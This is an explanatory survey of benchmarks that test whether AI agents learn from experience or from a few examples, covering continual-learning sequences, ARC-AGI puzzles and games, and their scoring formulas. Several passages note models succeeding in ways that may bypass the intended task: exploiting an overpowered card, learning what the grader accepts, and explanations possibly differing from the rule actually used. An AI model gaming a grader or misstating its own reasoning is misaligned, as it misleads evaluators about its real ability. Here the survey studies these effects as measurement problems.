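| Fixing code in two projects | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | Which channels exist but are silent now |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 | Risk factors that several studies share |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy |
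| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city |

Asawa and colleagues argue that stringing together problems from existing benchmarks does not produce such a sequence, because those problems are independent and a strong model could solve them without learning anything. Their own coding sequence comes close to this, since it takes 19 problems from SWE-bench's pool. A model may have seen the fixes in training, which would leave it less to learn. This would not create a false gain from history, because runs with and without history would both benefit. Four of the 12 systems did worse on this sequence with their history than without it.

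### Plain history against managed memory

Asawa and colleagues tested five models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. They ran the models in several harnesses that handle memory differently. Plain in-context learning keeps the whole history in the model's input. With a notepad, the model updates its own notes at every turn. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. The table shows seven of the 12 combinations.

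| Harness and model | Normalized reward | Normalized gain | Cost of all six sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history, Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Plain history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

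Even the best learner used only 25.4% of its headroom. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the evidence supports this for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 gained as much as plain in-context learning did, and considerably more on the database sequence.

The ranking may also depend on sequence length. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) objects that a full history grows with every problem and the model must reprocess it each time, so the cost keeps rising. It recommends measuring performance and cost late in a long run instead of averaging over a short one. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that many agents will work through far longer sequences than theirs.

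### When experience does harm

Some systems did better without memory. In the poker sequence, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it started each hand fresh, but 115 when it had a notepad. Five of the 12 systems had negative gains at poker, possibly because the opponent changes several times, and a strategy that exploits a player who calls every bet can lose money against an aggressive one.

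Asawa and colleagues blame stale beliefs and false generalizations for much of the harm. Agents also overreacted to recent events. In the sales sequence, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales for the next five years. Its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided it had underestimated demand, so it forecast growth of about 16% a year for the same product, disregarding several years of data.

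Another agent failed to use information from earlier studies when estimating survival for 36 groups of patients. The latest study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the groups. Earlier studies had included such variables, but the agent dismissed these groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and submitted the same estimates for all 28. It scored almost nothing on that study. A recall test might have shown that the relevant facts were in the agent's history, but the agent did not apply them to the new problem.

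### How far to trust a measured gain

A gain is the difference between two noisy scores. Asawa and colleagues averaged five stateful runs of most systems but ran the stateless baseline only once. Their margins of error for gain are identical to those for reward on every sequence, so the gain margins leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) instead averages five stateless runs and compares every method that uses the same model against that average.

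A large gain can also reflect a very poor baseline. In the survival sequence, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems but the lowest score. Even with its notes, its estimates would have been more accurate if it had given every group the study's average survival rate.

Gain also combines the ability to explore with the ability to learn from experience, because an agent that explores well gathers better evidence to learn from. *AhaBench* (2026), which tests whether agents reuse what they learn from earlier puzzles, offers a way to separate the two. It gives every learning method the same recorded experience, then compares each method's score on a new puzzle with the score of an agent that starts without that experience. Reusing the recordings also reduces the number of new episodes for each agent from 672 to 84.

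### Newer models and a board game

Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard lists only the original 12 systems and gives the best gain as 24.1%, while their paper reports 25.4%. Later work is hard to compare with theirs. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) uses all six sequences but changes how agents encounter them, and states that its results are not strictly comparable. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) reports normalized reward but not gain, so its scores alone do not show how much the agents learned from experience.

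A test of practice at a single game gives better evidence about newer models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has agents play a little-known board game ten times, taking notes as they go. Each agent's score is the number of objectives it completes, out of 21, in the better of its last two games. To measure learning, Epoch takes this score and subtracts the agent's best score in a separate run, in which it plays only two games and knows that both count.

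Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence of learning, with models' learning scores near zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra games in one setting, and other leading models had gained two to three. Epoch also found that more capable models took better notes. The low gains in Continual Learning Bench come from models released by April 2026, so they may understate what current systems can learn.

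High scores on the game are not evidence of learning on their own. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, as the best human player also did. An agent that found such a trick in its first game could get the same final score as one that found it in its tenth. Epoch has since banned the card because it let players bypass much of the strategy.

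Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch, argued that the benchmark gave agents too little help with learning. Agents let their notes fill with irrelevant anecdotes and did not correct contradictions. The auditors suggested forcing agents to reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it considers keeping useful notes part of the ability it wants to measure. The learning scores therefore reflect how well agents learn with a simple notes folder, and better memory software might raise them.

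### Forward and backward transfer

Researchers were measuring transfer long before language-model agents, mostly in neural networks that learned one task after another by changing their weights. David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato gave the standard formulas in 2017. Suppose a network trains on T tasks in order. Let R(i, j) be its score on task j after training on the first i tasks, and b(j) its score on task j before any training. Then

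backward transfer = the average of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over tasks 1 to T − 1

forward transfer = the average of R(j − 1, j) − b(j) over tasks 2 to T

Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks. A negative value means the network has forgotten some of what it learned. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on tasks the network has not yet trained on.

Suppose a network learns to book flights, then hotels, then trains. Its score on flights falls from 80% right after it trains on them to 65% at the end of the sequence, while its score on hotels rises from 70% to 75%. Backward transfer is the average of −15 and +5, or −5 points. Just before it trains on hotels, it scores 30% on them, up from 10% before any training. Just before it trains on trains, it scores 50% on them, up from 20%. Forward transfer is the average of +20 and +30, or +25 points.

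These formulas need some changes for agents. An agent built on a pretrained model can already do part of each task, so forward transfer should be measured as its gain over a stateless run of the same agent when it first meets a new task. Backward transfer is harder to measure because the tester has to retest the agent on old tasks after it has worked on new ones. The poker sequence partly does this, since the opponent who calls every bet appears in hands 1–20 and again in hands 51–60.

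### Stability and plasticity

Continual Learning Bench divides gain in a related way. A variant is a stretch of the sequence in which conditions stay the same, such as the database before its migration. Asawa and colleagues call the gain on the first problem of each variant stability, because the agent has only its earlier experience to work with. They call the gain on the remaining problems plasticity, because the agent can also adapt to what it has just seen.

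Each part is the average gain on its problems, multiplied by their share of all problems and divided by the system's overall headroom, so the two parts add up to the normalized gain. Suppose a system has a headroom of 0.8, and one problem in ten is the first of a variant. If the system gains an average of 0.16 on those first problems and 0.40 on the rest, its stability is 0.1 × 0.16 / 0.8, or 2%, and its plasticity is 0.9 × 0.40 / 0.8, or 45%.

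Plasticity is more than 20 times as large as stability, mostly because it covers more problems. The average gain within variants was only 2.5 times the average gain at their start. Systems can be compared with one another on stability, but comparing a system's stability with its own plasticity provides little information about how it learns.

By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning, although it adapted less well to new information. Plain history and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain history had almost no stability, so they learned within each variant but carried little over to the next.

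The stability scores are based on few observations. If the migration is the only change of variant in the database sequence, stability there depends on questions 1 and 21, and the agent has no experience to use at question 1. Plasticity scores can reflect knowledge from an earlier variant as well as adaptation to the new one, because that knowledge can keep helping long after the new variant's first problem.

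### Learning reusable skills

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn experience into written skills, or instructions they can reuse on later tasks. The benchmark has 100 tasks in each of five fields: healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. The tasks come from existing benchmarks and run roughly from easy to hard, so an agent's scores could fall along the sequence even while it learned.

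In the sequential runs, the agent attempts a task, receives feedback from the grader, and can then add to its library of skills or revise it. In the independent runs, it loses its history and its library before every task. Sequential runs scored higher in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, by an average of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.3-Codex improved most in healthcare, from 0.379 to 0.614, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 0.660 to 0.652 in mathematics.

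This comparison separates learning from prior ability because the same model attempts the same tasks in both conditions. It does not show what the agent learned or whether the skill library helped. To test the library, Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 in three of the fields with their history and feedback but no library. On tasks with valid outputs in every condition, the average was 0.469 for independent runs, 0.585 with history and feedback, and 0.582 with all three. The library therefore did not raise the average. Similarly, most of the memory systems in Continual Learning Bench did not outperform plain history.

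The library did help with tasks that required an exact answer, where it won five of six comparisons and tied the other. History alone did better in five of six comparisons on open-ended tasks, perhaps because the written skills led agents to follow earlier solutions too closely.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning to give answers the grader would accept. On healthcare questions with short, exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.321 to 0.857, with or without the library. The model seems unlikely to have learned that much medicine from a few dozen tasks, so it may have learned partly how to phrase its answers. That is still adaptation, but it might not transfer to a hospital that records answers differently.

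It is also unclear how much the tasks have in common. The researchers checked this by using a language model to match equivalent skills. The five preceding tasks covered 25.7% of the skills that a task required, compared with 20.4% when the tasks were in random order. A small gain in a field could mean that the agent learned poorly or that the earlier tasks involved little it could reuse.

### A sequence without a reset

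The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, resembles real work more closely. It contains 120 tasks, each with five levels, from 89 professional roles. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes in the newer version. It then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the design's security, and writes a notice for customers whose chips have the bugs.

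The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels when it could submit its work once. It passed 47.7% in a run where it received feedback on a failed submission and could try again. Even then, it completed all five levels of only 28 tasks. The harness also made a large difference. With a second try, six models averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw.

These scores do not separate learning from prior ability. A system that remembered nothing could score well if it was good enough at chip design, law and accounting. The paper acknowledges that isolating the value of retained knowledge would require a matched run in which the agent's memory is reset before each task, and the benchmark has no such run. The improvement from the second try does not isolate learning either, because another attempt can raise a score even without feedback, as pass@k shows.

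The drop in scores from level 1 to level 5 could occur even if agents were learning, because an agent that fails a level also fails every level after it. The work also gets more demanding. A submission must meet every item on a checklist to pass, and the average checklist grows from about 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. An agent with a 98% chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, would pass 68% of level 1 checklists and 48% of level 5 checklists.

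Strict checklists also make the results sensitive to grading errors. The AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual items, which would average nearly one disagreement per level. A single wrongly failed item can end a task, though not every disagreement changes the outcome.

Adding a stateless run would be complicated because the instructions or checklist in 88 of the 120 tasks refer to files from earlier levels. Erasing those files would remove material the agent needs, but keeping them would let it read its earlier conclusions. A tester would have to decide which files count as the agent's memory and which belong to the task. Resetting only between tasks, as the paper suggests, avoids this problem but measures only what carries over from one task to another.

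### From one research problem to the next

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng et al., 2026) tests transfer between machine-learning research tasks. In each task, an agent has 30 minutes to write code, run experiments and submit a solution. A task might be to predict electricity use or find an equation that fits some data. The tasks are grouped into sequences of three to five that share useful methods but need different solutions. The paper compares a stateful agent, which keeps its session and files throughout a sequence, with a stateless agent, which starts each task with a new session and an empty workspace.

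Because both runs use the same agent, tasks and time limits, this design does separate learning from prior ability. The researchers also gave the datasets neutral names so that agents could not recognize a famous one and apply a known solution. They compared the first working solution, the final solution, and search efficiency, which is the best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. An agent that finds a solution scoring 0.8 after five minutes and never improves on it has an efficiency of 0.67. If it finds the same solution after 15 minutes, its efficiency is 0.40.

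The table gives the gains in points on a 100-point scale.

| Agent's model | Gain in search efficiency | Gain in final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents searched more efficiently when they could use their history, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. Its median gain was 1.3 points, so a few large improvements account for much of its average. The stateful agents led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points by the deadline.

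Most of the benefit was a faster or better start. Kimi K3 reached its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner with its history, perhaps because it could reuse code from earlier tasks. When Qin and colleagues compared only the progress that agents made after their first working solution, all five did slightly or substantially worse with their history than without it.

Most comparisons use a single pair of runs. When the researchers repeated the GPT-5.6-Sol comparison three times, its gain in search efficiency varied by up to 7.1 points, more than its average gain. The smaller gains in the table could therefore be noise, though the gains of more than 20 points are less likely to be.

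A final experiment tested whether the content of an agent's memories mattered. Every task began with a new session, and some agents received cards that summarized lessons from earlier experiments. The cards came either from earlier tasks in the same energy-systems sequence or from an unrelated sequence. Compared with unrelated cards, relevant cards improved the first solutions of Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol by 2.6 to 5.9 points but made their searches less efficient. Relevant cards had the opposite effects on Sonnet 4.6. In one run, very specific cards kept it using a weaker type of model.

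Compared with no cards, unrelated cards improved the final solutions of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about as much as relevant cards did. The improvement may therefore have come from general advice about running experiments, or from chance, rather than from anything the agents had learned about energy data. If the only comparison had been with no memory, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the earlier tasks.

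## Testing whether a rule is learned from a few examples

A test of practice gives an agent dozens of tasks to learn from. The puzzles that grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper usually provide only two to four worked examples of a rule, which the system must then apply to a new case. The leading models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, but researchers disagree about whether the models have learned the rules the designers intended.

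### Chollet's formula

Chollet measures information by algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. The formula compares three quantities, each divided by the length of the shortest adequate solution to a task.

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing from the shortest program that does best on the training examples. It is close to 0 if a program that fits the examples also handles new cases, and close to 1 if fitting the examples is almost no help. Priors are the share of the solution that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant information that the examples supply during training, counting at each step only what the system does not already have. For one task and one course of training, the score is

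generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over the courses of training that bring the system to a chosen level of skill, and then over tasks, weighting each task by its importance.

Suppose a task has a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and two systems each start with half of the solution. One learns the missing half the first time it appears in the examples, so it scores 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.6. The other has to see that half three times before learning it, so it scores 0.6 / (0.5 + 1.5), or 0.3. Both end up equally skilled, but the first learned twice as efficiently.

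Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program that produces a given result, and nobody knows how much of a solution a trained network already contains. Chollet's puzzle set, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is instead designed to hold priors and experience roughly constant. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, and is meant to require only basic knowledge of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. The ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved, so it approximates the formula only if the systems being compared start with similar knowledge.

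### One puzzle, from examples to answer

ConceptARC is a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside". In one, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid.

The first example shows three shapes on a black background. From top to bottom, they are a two-cell red bar, a nine-cell blue square and a three-cell green bar. Only the blue square remains in the output. The rule could be to keep the blue shape, the largest shape or the middle one.

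The second example has four shapes: a yellow bar of two cells, a green rectangle of eight, a red square of four and a blue bar of three. The green rectangle and the red square remain, so the rule can't be to keep blue shapes or to keep only one shape. Removing the top and bottom shapes fits both examples, but so does removing the two smallest.

The test grid has five shapes, with the largest at the top. The intended rule removes the top and bottom shapes, while the alternative rule keeps the largest shape. The solver must produce the whole output grid, and a single wrong cell counts as a failure.

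Models make this kind of mistake on the real puzzle. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to produce the grid and state their rule. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by color number and removed the first two. This rule fit the examples but produced the wrong grid. Gemini could use color numbers because models usually receive the grids as digits, such as 1 for blue and 2 for red. The numbers are supposed to be arbitrary, and people who see the colored grid can't use them.

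### From failure to 91%

In 2024, a competition offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The best entry scored about 54%. Soon afterward, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a separate test set, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle, according to Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

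Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competition, lists the winning score for 2025 as 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. The 2026 results came out on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before, and that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the Grand Prize.

Competition entries run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize tests commercial models separately, and these score even higher. The table gives scores from ARC Prize's *Results* for October and November 2026.

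| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 84.5% | 49.3% |

ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models, and ARC-AGI-2 barely does, although it still shows large differences among smaller ones.

Many of the successful systems use what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the previous competition's technical report, calls a refinement loop. For each puzzle, the system proposes a solution, then repeatedly gets feedback and revises it. The examples include correct outputs, so a system can write a program for its proposed rule, run it on the example inputs and see where the results are wrong.

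*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 entry that works this way. Several agents, all using a compressed version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, independently write and test programs for the same puzzle. A refiner component then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, and Frieder credits the combination of many design and training choices rather than any single technique.

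A program can pass every example without following the intended rule. In the puzzle with the shapes, a program that removed the two smallest shapes would pass every example but fail on the test grid.

### What the systems know beforehand

The competition scores give little information about how much a system knew before it saw a puzzle. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a system that has no neural network and relies on hand-written pattern detectors for basic concepts. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles. Those detectors count as priors in Chollet's formula.

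In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, with the test answers hidden. A large language model that also scored 44% would have had far more training, some of it probably relevant, but the score would not reflect that difference.

More examples can also raise a system's score without making it learn more efficiently. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 1,600 new puzzles with three examples each, and it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24 examples per puzzle, the same design got 77.4% right and outperformed every large model in the study.

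Keeping the test puzzles secret does not solve this problem, because developers can train on the public puzzles and on thousands of similar ones they generate. *ARC Prize 2025* warns that model performance still depends on how well training covers the relevant knowledge, which creates new forms of contamination. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per puzzle as a measure of efficiency. The cost shows how much computing a system used to solve each puzzle, but not how much it had already learned about puzzles of that kind.

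### Right grids from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC's 480 test grids, and classified the rules that the models stated. When the models received the grids as digits and could run Python code, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But o3 stated the intended rule for only 72.7% of the grids it got right, compared with 72.4% for Gemini, 80.3% for Claude and 91.1% for people.

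In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the color in the middle of a row. Claude instead found the least frequent values, sorted them, and returned the second smallest if there were several. This rule matched the examples and gave the right answer, but it would fail on many other rows.

The comparison with people is less certain than it looks. The researchers could not classify 18.8% of the rules that people gave with correct grids, and the 91.1% leaves these out. With them included, the figure for people could be anywhere from 74.0%, which is close to the models', to 92.8%, depending on how many of those cases people had the intended rule in. People also saw colored pictures instead of digits, so the color numbers could not have misled them.

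A small follow-up experiment suggests that newer models also depended on the digits. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as a question mark for 1, and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Some of this drop may come from difficulty reading unfamiliar grids rather than from losing numerical shortcuts.

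Accuracy can also underestimate what a model has learned. When o3 received pictures, it got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often misjudged the size of the grid or put a shape slightly out of place.

### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

A model could find an answer one way and then make up a different explanation. Beger and colleagues checked for this by comparing each stated rule with the grid the model produced. With digits as input, the rule matched the grid in 92% to 98% of cases, including cases where the grid was wrong.

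This is good evidence that the explanations were not arbitrary. However, if two rules give the same test grid, a match cannot show which one the model used. Wrong grids are more informative, because a model that makes the mistake its stated rule would produce is probably using that rule or something close to it. The rule may also change from run to run. On a subset of 48 test grids, the models' stated rules stayed in the same category across all three attempts only slightly more than half the time.

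Testers can check whether a model has learned a rule without relying on explanations by giving it more test grids. Each of the 1,600 puzzles that Mondorf and colleagues created has ten. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open-weight models they tested, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

Careless errors could explain some of these failures. A model that always knew the rule and applied it correctly 95% of the time would still get at least one of ten grids wrong on about 40% of the puzzles. But if careless errors were the only problem and were equally likely on every grid, a model that solved 23% of whole puzzles would get about 86% of individual grids right. This model got only 63.5% right, so it must have done much worse on some puzzles than on others, perhaps because it had found only part of the rule.

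Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity after it had read the examples, and checked whether puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving objects, produced similar activity. In the layer where this effect was strongest, two puzzles with the same operation produced more similar activity than two with different operations 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Visual similarity explained little of this. The model therefore seems to represent something more general than how the grids look, but the researchers have not shown that it uses this information to solve the puzzles.

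### Using one rule in five ways

Someone who understands the rule about top and bottom shapes can do more than apply it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, a benchmark published in September, test five other uses of a rule:

- writing a program that carries it out
- judging which of five input-output pairs follow it
- inventing a new pair that follows it
- repairing a pair that breaks it
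- working backward from an output to a possible input

On the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, the five models' accuracy on ordinary test grids ranged from 63% to 89%. They passed all five other tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points. The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 was less accurate than MiniMax M2.5 on ordinary grids (63.4% against 72.9%) but passed all five other tests on more of the puzzles (38.6% against 20.6%).

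Much of the drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. To account for this, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% when given a single test five times. Without the test of inventing new pairs, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures on these puzzles look like ordinary inconsistency that would also appear if the model repeated a single test.

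The benchmark's evidence that models contradict their own rules is also weaker than it seems. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, the answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time, but a wrong answer will almost always disagree with a correct program. The model also started each test in a new session, so it could not see its program and had to infer the rule again.

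On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. This suggests that they can do much worse on unfamiliar puzzles, but there is no comparable figure for people because the researchers checked only that at least one colleague could solve each puzzle in the ordinary way. Most of the models also ran with low reasoning effort, and the leading laboratories have since released stronger models.

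### New rules in written material

In ordinary work, people often learn a rule by reading it instead of inferring it from examples. To test whether a model can do this, the tester needs rules that are new to the model. Mitchell describes a simple version with letters. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "ghi" should change to "ghj". But if the instructions give a new alphabet in which "l" comes after "i", the answer becomes "ghl". A model that relies on the familiar alphabet will get this wrong. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are several generations old, but the method still works for newer ones.

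The airline tasks in τ-bench require a model to follow a longer document, the company's written policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy, GPT-4o's score fell sharply, so it had evidently been using the document. GPT-3.5's score hardly changed. Like the gain from practice, the difference between scores with and without the document separates what a model learned during the test from what it could already do.

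An airline's policy may match what the model would do without the document, so removing the document can miss cases in which the model does not use it. A stricter test would also change some of the rules, for example by allowing three travel certificates per booking instead of one, and check whether the model's decisions changed to match.

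## Testing adaptation to an environment with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026 to succeed its grid puzzles, consists of 135 small computer games. The player gets no worked examples or written rules and has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then win in few moves.

### One game, from the first move to the last level

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. A game offers some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts. An AI system's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains how to submit a move. Human testers got the same prompt.

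The player controls ls20, one of the public games, with four arrow keys. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the preview version. On the first level, the player has to find an object that changes the shape of a key and use it until the key opens the exit. Nothing looks like a real key, because ARC Prize bars letters, numbers and recognizable pictures. A bar shows how many steps remain before the level restarts. The only sign of success is that the next level appears.

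The second level adds pellets that refill the step counter. On the third, the key has a color as well as a shape, so a player who considers only shape gets stuck. Later levels add more mechanics, and in the last one the player can see only the area nearby. Each level keeps the earlier mechanics, so the player needs to remember what they have learned.

The first level of every game is a deliberately easy tutorial. A player pressing keys at random would win ls20's tutorial about once in 355 attempts. ARC Prize's general limit for random play was one success in 10,000 attempts.

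### How people set the baseline

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a testing center in San Francisco. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. They played each game once, were prompted to stop after 20 minutes, and had to stop after 30. They could restart the current level but not return to an earlier one. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

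ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game can be solved by some people, not that a typical player can solve them all. In the public results that accompany ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished r11l, six of 13 finished ls20, and two of 12 finished sp80.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. The median leaves out people who got stuck, so the baseline for a hard final level may come from only a few strong players. For the last level of sp80, it would be the higher of two players' counts.

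ARC Prize originally set its baseline using the second-best player, but switched to the median in April 2026 because a lucky early choice could make the baseline unreasonably low.

### Scoring a level

The benchmark's measure is relative human action efficiency. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system took, then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)^2)

A level the system does not complete scores 0. The paper's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115% as the maximum.

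Suppose the baseline is 50 actions, roughly what the sixth level of the game vc33 takes. A system that needs 100 actions scores (50/100)^2, or 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 100%. One that needs 40 would score 156%, but scores are capped at 115%. A system reaches the cap by using only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so systems that play slightly better than humans and systems that play far better can both score 115%.

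The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. ls20 has seven levels, whose weights add up to 28, so the first level counts for 1/28 of the score and the last for 7/28. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that plays the first six levels perfectly but never finishes the seventh gets at most 21/28, or 75%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

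The formula can give a system 100% even if it falls short of the human baseline on one level, although ARC Prize describes that score as matching or beating the baseline on every level. For example, a system that reaches the cap on the first six levels of ls20 and takes a third more actions than the baseline on the seventh still scores 100%.

To limit costs, the official test stops a system that has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level. Finishing at that point would earn only 4% for the level, so ARC Prize considers the loss negligible. However, a system that is cut off also misses the later levels, which carry more weight. The rule could therefore lower the score more for a system that learns slowly at first and then plays well.

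### Why the score counts actions

A preview competition in the summer of 2025 scored programs mainly on how many levels they completed. Rudakov and colleagues entered a program that does not learn the rules. It divides each frame into patches of a single color and guesses which might be buttons. It then builds a map in which each distinct screen is a point and each action is a link to another screen. At each step it tries an untested action, or takes the shortest known route to a screen that has one.

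With up to 96,000 steps per game, this program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six games. When Rudakov and colleagues limited every method to 4,000 steps per game, the program completed ten levels in the three private games, while an agent built on GPT-4.1 completed five and random play completed six.

Because the score counts actions, the search program would score 0.01% on a level if it needed 5,000 actions and people needed 50. It also failed on ls20 from the third level on because there were too many possible screens to explore, most of which a player who understands the rules can ignore.

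ARC Prize uses the number of actions as a proxy for several things, including how much experience a system needs and how much risk it takes while exploring. It counts only a player's first run, since later runs would partly measure memory of the solution.

Reasoning, tool calls and other internal work do not count as actions. *Memento 3* (2026) points out that an agent can build its own model of a game, run it and replay moves in it without adding to its action count. A system can therefore search through thousands of possibilities, as long as it does so in a simulation that it has worked out for itself. This is a fair rule for measuring how much experience a player needs, because people can also plan in their heads without acting. The systems are still expensive to run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $340 per game on its best run, while a human tester cost about $13.

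### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games and now reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness uses the same minimal interface for every provider and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the provider's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarize long histories (called compaction).

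The table gives results for both, combining scores from *ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's results list with the figures Faisal reports for the separate harnesses. The list omits the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but that harness must be the adapter if the standard score is 81.2%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | — |
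| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
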